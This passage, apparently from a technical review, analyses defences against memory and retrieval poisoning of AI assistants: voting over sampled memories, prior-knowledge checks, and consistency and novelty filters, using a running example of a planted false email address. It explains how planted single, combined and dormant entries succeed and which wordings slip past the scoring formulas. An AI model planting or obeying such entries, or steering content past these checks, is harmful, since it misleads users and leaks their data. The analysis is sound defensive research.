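|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 45% | 40.2% | not tested |
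| 3 | 20 | 60% | 68.4% | not tested |
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 12 | 68% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 80% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The measured rates are close to the bound, so the worst-case assumption is realistic for this kind of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a rate of 8.0% with one planted entry and 20 candidates. In a separate test, the attacker used ordinary conversation to make the assistant write the false entry itself. Voting reduced attack success in that test from 65.3% to 5.3% over 150 trials.

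When Sharma used reworded versions of the planted text, the rates were slightly above the bound in all three small-store settings (43.1%, 83.1% and 96.2%). The differences are within sampling error, and Sharma attributes them to a tight bound. But the proof also has a small gap, because it assumes that a malicious answer needs more than half of the runs to win, while the algorithm returns the most common of three labels. With five runs, two malicious answers can tie with two labelled "neither" if the fifth is correct. With seven runs, three malicious answers can win against two correct answers and two labelled "neither".

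Keeping the bound near 10% takes 21 candidates for one planted entry, 39 for two and 57 for three. The ChatGPT users in the study by Dash and colleagues had about 32 saved entries on average, so an average store would be too small to keep the bound that low against two planted entries. Each question also needs ten model calls instead of one, although most can run at the same time.

### The same arithmetic for a true fact

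Sharma applies the formula only to planted entries. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, apply it to a true fact that appears in only one entry.

The sampling step doesn't depend on what an entry says, so a true entry also appears in each sample with probability $k/m$. Suppose the model abstains whenever that entry is missing, because nothing else in the store answers the question. The chance that most runs include the entry is then 10.4% with 20 candidates and 41.5% with 11. If abstentions count as votes, the assistant will usually fail to give an answer that is in its memory.

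Changing the settings doesn't separate planted entries from true unique facts. With 20 candidates, going from five runs to eleven lowers the bound on a planted entry from 10.4% to 3.4%, and it lowers the chance of recovering a true unique fact by the same amount. Larger samples raise both. Once the sample size $k$ is more than half the number of candidates $m$, a lone entry appears in most runs more often than not, whether it's true or planted.

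In Dana's store, all eight entries could be candidates. With five samples of three entries each, any one entry has a 28% chance of appearing in most of the samples. That limits the false address for Maya fairly well, but it also means that entry 4, Dana's penicillin allergy, will usually fall short of a majority when Dana asks which medicines to avoid. The correct day for choir practice is more likely to reach a majority because entries 3 and 8 both point to Tuesday. A sample has a 64% chance of containing at least one of them, and there is a 75% chance that most samples will. If an attacker planted an entry that moved choir to Thursdays, the correct entries would appear more often than the false one.

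In Sharma's test on clean questions, with no attack, the assistant answered 90% correctly without voting and 85% with it, which seems at first to contradict these figures. The main store had ten genuine entries, and each of the five samples contained five of them, so a fact stated in only one entry would have been in most of the samples exactly half of the time. If the questions had depended on such facts, accuracy with voting should have been about 50% or lower.

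The 85% accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. Sharma ran 80 of these trials across four settings. If they were split evenly, each setting had 20 trials, and 85% means 17 correct answers. A result that good would occur about once in 800 attempts if the true rate were 50%. More probably, several entries helped to answer the same question, or the model could give an acceptable answer from general knowledge. Sharma doesn't describe the clean questions, but general knowledge did help in one attack scenario, where the false answer about approved vendors succeeded in only 7% of trials in the small store, compared with 38% overall. A model has no such knowledge of Dana's allergies, so we can't use the 85% figure to judge how well voting would preserve unique personal facts.

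### Whether abstentions count

A voting system needs a rule for "I don't know" answers. If it discards them, a lone entry that gives an answer wins unopposed. If it counts them, that entry usually loses, except in stores so small that most samples contain it.

RobustRAG's keyword method discards responses that give no answer. *KohakuRAG* (2026), a question-answering system that votes over repeated runs to improve accuracy, has a setting that does the same whenever at least one run gives an answer. In its example, three runs answer "a", one answers "b" and one is blank, so dropping the blank doesn't change the result. But if four runs were blank and the fifth gave an address, that address would win.

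SMSR draws five samples. If the system discards abstentions, a lone entry wins whenever it is in at least one of them. If abstentions count as votes, it has to be in at least three.

| Treatment of abstentions | Chance that a lone entry wins, 20 candidates | Chance that a lone entry wins, 11 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 76% | 95% |
| Counted | 10% | 42% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the model uses the entry every time it reads it. They apply equally to a planted entry and a true one.

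A compromise, such as requiring support from two runs out of five, gives 37% and 75%, again for both kinds of entry. Any rule that only counts supporting runs has this limitation, because sampling gives both kinds the same distribution of support.

Abstention might still be better for some tasks. If Dana asks the assistant to send private photographs, replying "I don't have a reliable address" is better than sending them to an attacker. But an assistant that fails to mention a penicillin allergy can also cause serious harm, so counting abstentions isn't safe for every kind of fact. Attack success rates don't reflect this harm, because a wrongly withheld answer counts as a success for the defence.

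### The consistent minority effect

A system designed to count abstentions may still fail to do so if it compares answers as strings of text. Suppose two of five runs give the same false spending limit. The other three abstain in different words: "I don't know", a statement that the policy is not in memory, and a suggestion to ask the finance department. The false answer is the only string that appears twice, so it wins even though most runs abstained. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect.

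In one pass through the 15 scenarios, counting strings gave an attack success rate of 93.3%. Counting the judge's labels on the same answers gave 13.3%, and the false answer no longer won in 12 of the scenarios. Over 450 trials, the rate with labels was higher, at 37.8%, so the real reduction was probably closer to two and a half times than to seven.

Two matching answers win if all the others differ. A lone entry appears in at least two of five samples 37% of the time with 20 candidates and 75% of the time with 11, so string counting loses much of the protection that sampling provides. String counting also helps a true fact that appears in only one entry, for the same reason. The method favors definite answers because uncertainty can be expressed in many ways, and an address usually in far fewer.

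Some newer systems still count matching answer strings. *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (2026) gives picking the most frequent string as one way to choose the winner. A related bias may arise even when a system compares reasoning as well as final answers. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) describes a method that merges reasoning steps shared by several attempts at a problem. On logic questions where "uncertain" was correct and the vote was close, the method tended to choose a definite answer. This may be because arguments for uncertainty take more varied forms, so fewer of their steps merge.

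### Why the judge needs an answer to compare with

SMSR avoids the consistent minority effect by having the judge label answers as correct, malicious or neither. Differently worded answers then get the same label if they are all abstentions or all give the same false spending limit. Sharma checked the labels by having a stronger model judge 84 of the answers again, and the two judges agreed on 97.6% of them.

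Such labels are possible in Sharma's test because each scenario specifies the correct answer and the false one. As the algorithm is described, the judge receives only the question and the response. That might be enough to recognise an abstention, but a judge can't distinguish a false spending limit from a real one without information about the company's policy. For Dana's question, the judge would need Maya's real email address to label the stored one malicious. If the assistant had a trusted copy of the address, it could use that directly instead of voting.

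A judge without a reference answer could still group responses by meaning, putting all abstentions together and counting matching addresses as one answer. This would remove the effect of wording. Sharma's bound would still hold if the system required more than half of the runs to agree, since the proof depends on how often the planted entry appears, not on whether the judge recognises it as false. But this rule counts abstentions as votes, so with 20 candidates it would reject the dentist's true new address in about 90% of cases, just as it would reject Maya's false one.

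## Comparing entries with what the model already knows

Clustering and voting compare stored texts with one another. Another kind of check compares them with the model's prior knowledge. An attacker who can only write to the store can't alter that knowledge, so this check may expose a single false passage even when no other passage answers the question. But it requires the model to be able to answer the question without the stored texts, which it usually can't do when the question is about one user's life.

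### How the check works

TrustRAG's first stage clusters passages. Its second stage uses the model's own knowledge, in three steps:

1. The model answers the question from training alone, in fewer than 50 words. The prompt tells it to write "I don't know" if it is uncertain.
2. The model receives this answer together with the retrieved passages and consolidates them. It keeps information that agrees and drops passages that are irrelevant, conflict with the rest or read like instructions to the system.
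3. The model receives the consolidated text and its own earlier answer, with a warning that the outside text may be unreliable, and gives a final answer.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the San Jose Sharks ice hockey team plays. A planted passage gave Levi's Stadium as the team's new home. One genuine passage named the SAP Center, and three others gave no current venue. The model had already written "SAP Center" in step 1, so it dropped the planted passage in step 2. In another example, about the number of seasons of a television series, none of the remaining passages was relevant, so the correct answer came entirely from the model's training.

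The model answers before it reads the entries because models tend to follow whatever text is in the prompt. *ClashEval* (2024) gave models documents containing wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly on their own. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) found the same tendency in a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. On questions it could answer unaided, the model was right only 8% of the time when the prompt contained wrong context, even though it was allowed to use its own knowledge. The paper's own system, which has the model write out what it knows as separate notes, raised this to 67%.

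TrustRAG's second stage builds on *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024). In that system, the model writes a few short passages from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add. It then sorts these and the retrieved passages, each labeled with its source, into groups that agree. Finally, it proposes one answer per group and picks the most reliable, considering where the information came from and how many passages support it.

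This procedure can also correct the model. When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model wrote down the wrong actor's name. Four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, and Astute RAG selected that answer. The correction depended on several passages agreeing, and a fact stored in only one entry has no other passages to support it.

### How much protection comes from prior knowledge

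TrustRAG's second stage provides most of its protection against a single planted passage. The table shows the PoisonedRAG attack's success rates on Mistral-Nemo-12B with one planted passage, and the model's accuracy when it retrieves nothing.

| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 68% | 51% | 43% |
| Attack success, stage one only | 54% | 40% | 44% |
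| Attack success, stage two only | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| Attack success, both stages | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Accuracy without retrieval | 57% | 70% | 70% |

The last row helps to explain the others. Suppose stage two blocked every attack on a question that Mistral could answer unaided and none of the rest. On HotpotQA, 54% of attacks got past stage one, and stage two would leave 43% of those, or about 23% of all attacks. The same calculation gives 12% on Natural Questions and 13% on MS-MARCO. The measured rates are close to these estimates on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and lower on HotpotQA, where honest passages presumably helped as well. The calculation is rough because it assumes that attacks succeed equally often whether or not the model knows the answer.

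Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly by removing one part of TrustRAG at a time in experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. Without the model's own answer, a single planted passage succeeded 34% of the time on Natural Questions, 32% on HotpotQA and 35% on MS-MARCO. With the model's answer restored, the rates were 9%, 18% and 11%. HotpotQA had the highest remaining rate, and Llama's unaided accuracy was also lowest on that set, at 38%.

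In these experiments, removing stage one roughly doubled attack success on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, to 18% and 34%, but made no difference on MS-MARCO. This is unexplained, as is stage one's large effect on Llama when used alone. Removing all of stage two raised attack success more on every set, to between 47% and 50%.

If prior knowledge provides most of the protection, questions that the model can't answer unaided should get much less protection. The model's unaided accuracy on a question about Dana's sister is close to zero, so the calculation above predicts no benefit from stage two.

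### Which side of a conflict is right

Even when the model has an answer, a disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. Wang, Wan and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without passages from a real web search. In about 19% of cases, exactly one of the two answers was right. The model's own knowledge was correct in 47.4% of these conflicts and the retrieved text in 52.6%. Astute RAG picked the right side about 80% of the time, so comparing sources and supporting passages clearly helped.

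Pham and Tran express the decision as a form of Bayes' rule:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{text right}\mid E)}{P(\text{model right}\mid E)}=\log\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_m}+\log\frac{P(E\mid\text{text right})}{P(E\mid\text{model right})}$$

Here $\rho_c$ and $\rho_m$ are how often the text and the model are right when they disagree, and $E$ is the evidence about this case. If the disagreement is the same size whichever side is right, its size adds nothing to the last term. Pham and Tran checked this on AdaCAD, a method that gives retrieved text more weight the further it shifts the model's predictions. When the text was wrong, AdaCAD gave it an average weight of 0.375 if Llama could answer the question unaided and 0.367 if it couldn't.

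Always favoring the model's knowledge or always favoring the context works only where the favored source is usually right. Pham and Tran's benchmark scores each method by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. With correct context, Astute RAG scored 40 using the Qwen model, while methods that mostly follow the context scored 64–72. When they ran the ClashEval questions, 89% of which came with an altered document, Astute RAG did as well as their system. They attribute this to Astute RAG treating every document as unreliable, and it fell behind their system once a quarter of the documents were unaltered.

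Most entries in a personal store are honest, so a check that treats them all as suspect would often be wrong. Comparing entries about public facts with the model's knowledge could also flag true entries. If a museum changed its opening hours after the model's training ended, an entry with the new hours would contradict what the model learned in training.

### When the model has no answer

Suppose Dana asks for Maya's email address, and TrustRAG's second stage receives entries 7 (the false address), 2 (Maya lives in Leeds) and 6 (the dentist's new premises). In step 1 the model writes "I don't know". In step 2 nothing contradicts entry 7, and the other two entries don't answer the question. In step 3 the model has only the false address and no knowledge of its own, so it will probably give that address. Astute RAG would do the same. It would write no passage from memory and find one group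 that contains an address, so it would have no other answer to compare with it.

One of TrustRAG's instructions could change this result. Step 2 of the prompt tells the model to exclude documents that give a specific answer without context. Zhou and colleagues wrote this instruction to catch planted passages in a collection where genuine passages usually contain some explanation. A model that applied it strictly would discard "Maya's email address is maya@post.example", but it would also discard "Dana is allergic to penicillin" and almost every other entry in Dana's store.

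Pham and Tran describe the same choice mathematically, writing $\pi$ for the probability that an answer found in the text is right. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, accepting the text's answer has an expected score of $2\pi-1$, so the system should accept it when $\pi$ is above one half. With no answer from the model and no other evidence about the entry, $\pi$ is the share of such entries that are true. $\pi$ is therefore the same for the dentist's address as for Maya's, and if most entries in the store are true, the system accepts both.

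Real mistakes don't all cost the same. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ times as much as a right one is worth, which is an extension of their rule. Accepting is then worthwhile when

$$\pi>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If 95% of stored email addresses are true, the assistant should use them when a mistake does 10 times as much harm as a correct address does good (a threshold of 91%) and refuse when it does 20 times as much (95.2%). This rule could justify more caution with private photographs than with directions to a dentist. It still treats Maya's true address and a false one identically, because the stakes depend on the task and not on which address is stored.

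A model might also guess. There are so many possible email addresses that a guess would almost certainly differ from the stored one, whether or not the stored one is correct. Guesses based on what is typical are worse in one respect, because they count against unusual facts, which are often the ones most worth storing. Most people are not allergic to penicillin, so a model asked to guess would probably answer that Dana has no such allergy, which contradicts a true entry.

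| What the system does without prior knowledge | Maya's false address | Dentist's true address | True penicillin allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the entry | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Trusts only what the model can confirm | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Compares the entry with a guess | almost certainly rejects | almost certainly rejects | probably rejects |

### Tests on facts the model doesn't know

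No published test of TrustRAG or Astute RAG appears to use facts about an individual user. The nearest evidence comes from questions about obscure or specialised public knowledge.

Astute RAG did help on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 30% correctly unaided, 36% with ordinary retrieval and 44% with Astute RAG. But each question came with ten passages from a web search, so the system could also compare passages with each other. Even on the study's public questions, the model often wrote nothing from memory. It could write at most one passage per question and averaged 0.69, so it wrote none for about 31% of them.

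In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), three models scored only 1–6% without retrieval on two of the question sets. Astute RAG gained at most 0.2 points over simply putting all the passages in the prompt, and with GPT-4o-mini it cut accuracy on one set from 51.5% to 15%. These results are weak evidence of how Astute RAG handles facts that a model has never seen, because the questions have several valid answers, such as the birth years of different people called Michael Jordan, and a response had to include all of them. The models scored badly unaided partly because they tended to give only one answer, and Astute RAG also tries to settle on one.

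Pham and Tran's test on housing law is more relevant. Without the text, the Qwen model wrongly answered 60% of its 1,000 yes/no questions about statutes. Their system, which weighs the model's knowledge against the context, scored 2.0 on the same correct-minus-wrong scale, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the context. Its score rose to 8.8 when they set the system to assume that 99% of contexts were right, which made it rely less on the model's knowledge. They had predicted that the system would lose its advantage where the model lacked the knowledge, but here it did worse than simply reading the context.

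### A fallback that rejects what it can't confirm

Sharma's experiments on an invented company's policies are closer to the case of personal memory, because no model could have learned those policies in training. Alongside the SMSR voting system, Sharma tested a baseline modelled on A-MemGuard, a defence for agent memory. The baseline answers each question twice, once with the retrieved memories and once from training alone. If the answers differ, it returns the one from training.

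With one planted entry among 20 genuine ones, this baseline held attack success to 3.8% over 450 trials, compared with 8.0% for voting. Sharma's explanation is that the model could not verify the company's policies, so the check always flagged the planted answer. ("Always" is slightly too strong, since about 17 attacks succeeded.)

By the same reasoning, the check should flag the company's true policies. Suppose an employee asks about the real spending limit and no one has attacked the store. The model gives a figure when it answers from memory, but can only guess or give no figure when it answers from training. The two answers differ, so the employee doesn't get the figure.

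A strict version of this rule makes the memory store useless, because the employee gets the model's own answer whether or not the two answers agree. Turning the memory off would give the same protection with less computation. A looser comparison could let some stored details through, but it would need a way to distinguish a true spending limit from a false one.

Sharma reports accuracy on clean questions, but not for the fallback baseline. The baseline may have answered some of these questions correctly from general knowledge. Without its accuracy, the 3.8% attack success rate isn't enough to show that the baseline is a usable defence, because an assistant that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero.

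These results apply to Sharma's simplified baseline. The original A-MemGuard compares lines of reasoning drawn from several related memories, which is a different test.

### What general expectations cover

A defender of prior-knowledge checks could reply that a model can flag some claims as suspicious without any information about Dana, because some of its expectations apply to users it has never encountered. For example, it has learned that banks rarely change payment details by email, that medicines have usual dose ranges and that people seldom want all their mail copied to a stranger.

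Sharma's results give this reply some support. In the test where an attacker used ordinary conversation to make the assistant write the false entry, the undefended assistant resisted in three of the 15 scenarios. Sharma attributes this to the claims being implausible, and gives approved vendors and the acceptable use of company equipment as examples. But when Sharma planted the false entries directly and used voting in the small store, the claim about personal use of company laptops succeeded in 37% of trials, about the same as the overall average of 38%. The two methods stored different text, so a change of wording may have been enough to make the assistant accept a claim on the same subject.

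Expectations of this kind cover facts with a normal range or a usual procedure. They could make a model question a dangerous dose or a standing instruction to forward private mail. They don't help it choose between equally ordinary values, and much of what an assistant needs to remember about a user is ordinary in this way, such as a sister's email address, a dentist's street, the day of choir practice or the name of a child's teacher. An attacker who wants Dana's photographs therefore only needs an address that looks normal.

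Payment details fall somewhere in between. A new account number for Dana's landlord is just a string of digits, so the model has no basis for choosing the old number over the new one. It can, however, judge the change by how it arrived. If the assistant saved only "The landlord's account number is" and the digits, the entry no longer shows that the number came from an email, and the model can't make that judgment.

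## Comparing a new entry with what is already stored

If the memory store already holds an account number for Dana's landlord and an email gives a different one, software can detect the conflict before saving the new number. The older entry serves as an anchor, which is a trusted entry on the same matter that a check can compare with the new one.

The strongest evidence that comparing new entries with stored ones can work comes from *MemPoison*, a benchmark by Gao, Xia and colleagues. Their consistency check cut the success rate of single planted entries from 45% to 5%. But the benchmark usually supplies an anchor for the comparison, and the check treats genuine changes the same way as malicious ones.

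### How MemPoison tests a memory store

The benchmark has 1,227 hand-validated cases. Each case has some true background notes (the "clean context"), followed by one or more planted messages and then a request that depends on what the assistant remembers. Gao and colleagues run every case with and without the planted messages, and the model sees the three stored records that best match the request. The corruption rate is the share of answers in the runs with planted messages that match what the attacker wanted.

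Most cases come from work, such as office handovers, coding and software tools, although 180 involve everyday web tasks. The attacker tries to change a preference in 661 cases and a fact in 277. The rest target a standing instruction or the current state of a task. The tests cover ten models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, and three kinds of store. One store keeps each message whole, another splits messages into single facts, and the third adds summaries to the original notes.

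The attacks have three levels of difficulty:

- A single-record attack (353 cases) plants one entry that directly overwrites a fact, preference, instruction or state.
- A combined-record attack (253 cases) spreads the harmful content over several entries. Each is plausible alone, and the harm appears only when the assistant retrieves them together.
- A dormant attack (621 cases) plants an entry that has no effect until a later request meets some natural condition, such as Dana being abroad.

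Software labels the answers by comparing their words with the correct and malicious targets. When two people labelled a sample, the software labelled as corrupted all 193 answers that they both considered corrupted. It also labelled as corrupted 63 answers that both people found ambiguous, so the published rates are probably somewhat high. This bias should matter less for comparisons between defences.

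### The consistency check

The check doesn't use a language model. For a new entry $x$ and an anchor $m$, it computes a risk score from three signals:

$$r(x,m)=0.45\,a(x,m)+0.35\,s(x,m)+0.20\,u(x)$$

Here $a$ is the overlap in words between the entry and the anchor, $s$ indicates a mismatch in structured details such as email addresses, web domains or the addresses of online services, and $u$ indicates words that suggest an update, such as "replace" or "switch". The check calculates this score for every anchor and rejects the entry if the highest score is above 0.58.

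The idea is that a malicious overwrite should resemble the entry it replaces except for one important detail. Suppose Dana once told the assistant, "Maya's email address is maya@home.example." The attacker's entry 7 has the same sentence with a different address. If overlap means the share of the new entry's words that occur in the anchor, four of its five words match, so $a$ is 0.8. The addresses differ, so $s$ is 1, and nothing marks the entry as an update, so $u$ is 0. The score is 0.36 + 0.35 = 0.71, and the check rejects the false address.

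The table gives average corruption rates across the ten models. It also includes a second defence, a novelty filter that checks for unfamiliar content instead of conflicts.

| Attack | No defence | Consistency check | Novelty filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-record | 45.37% | 4.77% | 41.07% |
| Combined-record | 51.73% | 22.54% | 20.41% |
| Dormant | 76.72% | 27.80% | 54.07% |
| All cases | 62.55% | 20.09% | 43.39% |

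The check stopped about nine in ten of the single-record attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Many cases are variants of the same scenario, so Gao and colleagues also calculated the rates with each family of variants weighted equally. By that measure, the check reduced single-record corruption from 51% to 4%, so a few heavily repeated scenarios don't explain the result. Human reviewers had already discarded many single-record cases as too explicit or unrealistic, so the remaining attacks weren't the most blatant ones. Because the cases are fixed, the test doesn't measure how well the check would work against an attacker who knew the formula.

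### When there is no anchor

If a new entry shares no words with any anchor, $a$ is 0. The other two signals can contribute at most 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, which is below the threshold of 0.58. The check therefore admits every such entry.

The formula also determines how much overlap a rejection needs in other cases:

| Structured details conflict | Wording announces an update | Overlap needed for rejection |
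|---|---|---|
| No | No | never rejected |
| No | Yes | more than 84% |
| Yes | No | more than 51% |
| Yes | Yes | more than 7% |

Dana's actual store has no earlier email address for Maya. Entry 7 shares one word in five with entry 2 (Dana's sister Maya lives in Leeds), which contains no email address that could conflict. The score is 0.09, and the check accepts the false address.

An anchor isn't always enough either. Suppose an attacker plants "Dana has choir practice on Thursday evenings." This directly contradicts Entry 3, which has Tuesday, and six of the seven words match. But a weekday is not the kind of structured detail the check detects, and the sentence isn't worded as an update. The score is 0.39, so the false day is stored. Wording it as a switch to Thursdays would raise the score only to about 0.48.

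The check can also find a conflict where none exists, because the formula doesn't test whether two entries are about the same person. Suppose Maya's real address is in the store and Dana adds, "Tom's email address is tom@home.example." Three of the five words match the entry about Maya, and the two addresses differ. The score is 0.62, so the check rejects Tom's address even though it is correct. If the software ignored the word "is", the score would be 0.575 and Tom's address would just pass.

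How well the benchmark result applies to personal memory therefore depends on how often the benchmark cases supply an anchor. The researchers first write the clean context into the store without checking it, so that the check has something to compare new entries with. They don't report how often that context states the fact under attack, but it probably does in most cases. A single-record attack by definition overwrites an existing value. The models also answered about 94% of requests correctly when they could retrieve the clean context and very few when they could retrieve nothing, so the context usually contained the information they needed.

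Stored facts can give some protection without any check. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested a medical records assistant with an attack that redirected questions about one patient to another patient's records. With GPT-4o-mini and an empty store, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. After they added six true entries, two of them about the same patient, it succeeded about 7% of the time. The assistant retrieved three entries, and the older ones mostly kept the planted ones out. In a later test with a few more attack messages, success reached 38% when the assistant retrieved ten entries. The study used only one pair of patients, but its result fits the pattern in MemPoison, where attacks on subjects the store already covers are easier to stop.

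### Asking a language model to judge support

A language model would recognise that Tuesday and Thursday conflict, so it could correct the worst mistakes of a word-based score. Zhang and Li (2026) tested such a check in *ConsistencyGate*, mainly to catch a model's note-taking errors, not to stop attackers. Before the assistant saves a fact, a model rates how strongly the available context supports it, from 0 (contradicted) through 0.5 (ambiguous) to 1 (fully supported). The system averages five ratings and saves the fact if the average is at least 0.7.

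For two of their tests, Zhang and Li took facts from long conversations and made a false copy of each by changing one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. They put every correct fact into memory first, so the check always had a correct fact to compare against. Half of the candidates for saving were false. With the model Qwen2.5-32B, the share of false facts among those saved fell from 50% to 34% on one set of conversations and to 37% on the other.

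The published rates imply the following counts:

| Conversations | False facts rejected | True facts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 35 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Multi-Session Chat | 19 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

The check rejected 42% of the true facts from LoCoMo, although a correct version of each was already in the store. Zhang and Li attribute this to the prompt's requirement for explicit support, since the conversations only imply some facts and spread others over many turns. Three other models rejected between 32% and 48% of the true facts on that set. A model can therefore misjudge a new entry even when it has an anchor to compare it with.

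Whether this check accepts Maya's address depends on the context the model receives. If the model receives only related memories, none of them supports or contradicts the address, so a reasonable rating would be about 0.5. That is below the threshold, so the check would reject entry 7. It would also reject the dentist's true new address and, the first time Dana mentioned it, the penicillin allergy. If the model instead receives the message from which the assistant extracted the entry, it sees the attacker's email, which fully supports the false address, and the check accepts it.

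*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found this second problem in a store that several agents share. It tested A-MemGuard's consistency check on entries that cited supporting text. The check rejected 18% of the false entries with Llama and at most 1% with three other model families. With one of those three, a closed commercial family, it rejected no false entries but withheld a third of the true ones.

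### When a fact really changes

Suppose Maya leaves her old email provider and Dana tells the assistant, "Maya's email address is maya@new.example." The store still contains an entry with her old address. The new entry shares four of its five words with the stored one, gives a different address and has no wording that marks it as an update, so it scores 0.71. The attacker's address received the same score, so the check rejects both.

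| New entry | Closest anchor | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's false address | her old address | 0.71 | rejected |
| Maya's true new address | her old address | 0.71 | rejected |
| Tom's true address | Maya's old address | 0.62 | rejected |
| False day for choir | true day for choir | 0.39 | admitted |
| Maya's false address | the entry about Leeds | 0.09 | admitted |

No threshold can separate the first two rows. Announcing the change could make matters worse for Dana, since "switch" and "replace" raise the score no matter who uses them. If Dana's friends and relatives change their addresses more often than attackers invent new ones, most of the changes the check rejects will be genuine.

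In *MemPoison*'s runs without an attack, the models' accuracy was 93.71% with the check and 94.40% without it. The small difference is probably variation between runs, and the accuracy shows that the background notes remained usable. It does not show whether the check would reject a genuine update, because the assistant never has to save one in these runs. They contain only the clean context, which the check admits directly.

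For defences with adjustable thresholds, Gao and colleagues aimed to keep 85% of the harmless memories in a separate calibration set. If they tuned the consistency check this way and met the target, it rejected about 15% of those memories. The rejection rate could be much higher for memories that change existing facts, but they don't report how many of the memories did so.

The paper reports results on genuine updates for only one defence, a control that rejects everything. In that test, the researchers removed the critical information from the background notes and sent it later as a legitimate update. With the control in place, the models answered 2.2% of the requests correctly, and 3.7% of answers under attack still matched the attacker's target. The consistency check needs the same test, but the paper reports no such result for it.

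Sunil and colleagues designed a defence that gives each candidate entry a trust score and saves only high-scoring ones. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 entries it examined, which kept out every attack but also the harmless entries. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave a perfect score to 82 entries, 54 of which were malicious.

Research on how memory defences affect ordinary use has only begun. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences on ordinary conversations with no attack. A language model that screened each message for anomalies blocked only 9 of 2,250. Another defence judged each memory at retrieval and dropped 2.2% of them, so 15% of the questions lost at least one memory. In an audit of 50 dropped memories, only two contained a reason to drop them. Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy, which suggests that ordinary chat can be screened with little harm. But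 none of the four defences compares a new entry with older ones, and Bhowmik doesn't separately measure genuine updates, where a consistency check would intervene most often.

### Dates and the order of arrival

Storing the dates when each fact was valid can prevent some false alarms. *TOKI* (2026), a design for agent memory, defines a contradiction as two facts with the same subject and relation but different values and overlapping periods of validity. Under this definition, Tom's address doesn't contradict Maya's, and Maya's old address doesn't contradict her new one if the old one stopped being valid first.

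The definition still needs someone to supply the dates. If Dana says that Maya changed her address in May, the old fact ends in May and the conflict disappears, and the same happens if the attacker supplies the date. Some relations also allow several values at once. *TOKI* gives the example of a patient whose recorded medication is penicillin until a second entry names amoxicillin. The definition counts the two entries as contradictory while their dates overlap, but a person can take two medicines, just as Maya can have two working email addresses.

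Comparing a new entry with older ones also favours whichever came first. If entry 7 fills an empty slot and the store later treats it as an anchor, Dana's correction will get the same score of 0.71, and the check would keep the false address over the true one. Limiting anchors to trusted entries would prevent this, but the system would then need a way to decide which entries to trust.

Duplicate filters can have the same effect earlier in the process, because two contradictory entries may differ by only one word. In a test of contradiction detection, *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that the duplicate filter rejected 206 of 400 entries before they reached the detector. The system found 98 of the 200 contradictions, and the study attributes the misses to the filter, not the detector. When the filter rejects a contradictory entry, the conflict never reaches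 Dana or any later check, and the older value stays in place.

### The novelty filter

The novelty filter in MemPoison doesn't need an anchor on the same subject. It asks how unfamiliar a new entry is compared with everything in trusted memory:

$$r(x)=0.55\,n(x)+0.25\,q(x)+0.20\,e(x)$$

Here $n$ is the share of the entry's words that don't occur in trusted memory, $q$ measures whether structured details such as email addresses are new, and $e$ indicates suspicious external markers. The filter rejects entries that score above 0.68.

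A filter like this can reject a false lone entry on a new subject, but it can also reject a true one, since both are unfamiliar. Suppose Dana saves "Plumber Idris Cole: idris@cole.example." None of the words occurs in the store and the address is new, so the score is at least 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80, and the filter rejects the entry even though Dana may want to call the plumber again.

A planted preference in plain text can't score above 0.55 if it contains no address or external marker, even when every word is new. Microsoft found companies trying to save endorsements, and these would pass the filter if they named the company in ordinary words and left out its web address.

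Direct overwrites tend to pass as well, because they reuse familiar words. If trusted memory contains Maya's old address, it already has four of the five words in the attacker's version. The score is 0.11 + 0.25 = 0.36, provided the address doesn't count as a suspicious marker. This probably explains why the filter reduced single-record corruption only from 45.37% to 41.07%.

Dana's actual store has no address for Maya. The five entries from the earlier chats contain "Maya" and "is" but not "email" or "address". Entry 7 scores 0.33 + 0.25 = 0.58 and passes. The same sentence with Maya's true address would also score 0.58.

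| New entry | Novelty score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True email address for a new plumber | 0.80 or more | rejected |
| Maya's false address, no earlier address stored | 0.58 | admitted |
| Planted preference in plain text | 0.55 at most | admitted |
| Maya's false address, earlier address stored | 0.36 | admitted |

Each filter catches some of what the other misses. Gao and colleagues combined them with a rule that ranks records partly by their source, and overall corruption fell to 10.7%, the lowest rate in the study. The combination can also reject more true entries. Suppose an entry contains a new email address, has no update wording or suspicious marker, and enters a store that already holds someone else's address. The novelty filter rejects it if fewer than about 22% of its words are familiar, and the consistency check rejects it if more than about 51% of them match a stored entry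 that contains an address. Whether Dana can save a new contact would then depend largely on how the entry is worded.

### Attacks that use several entries or wait

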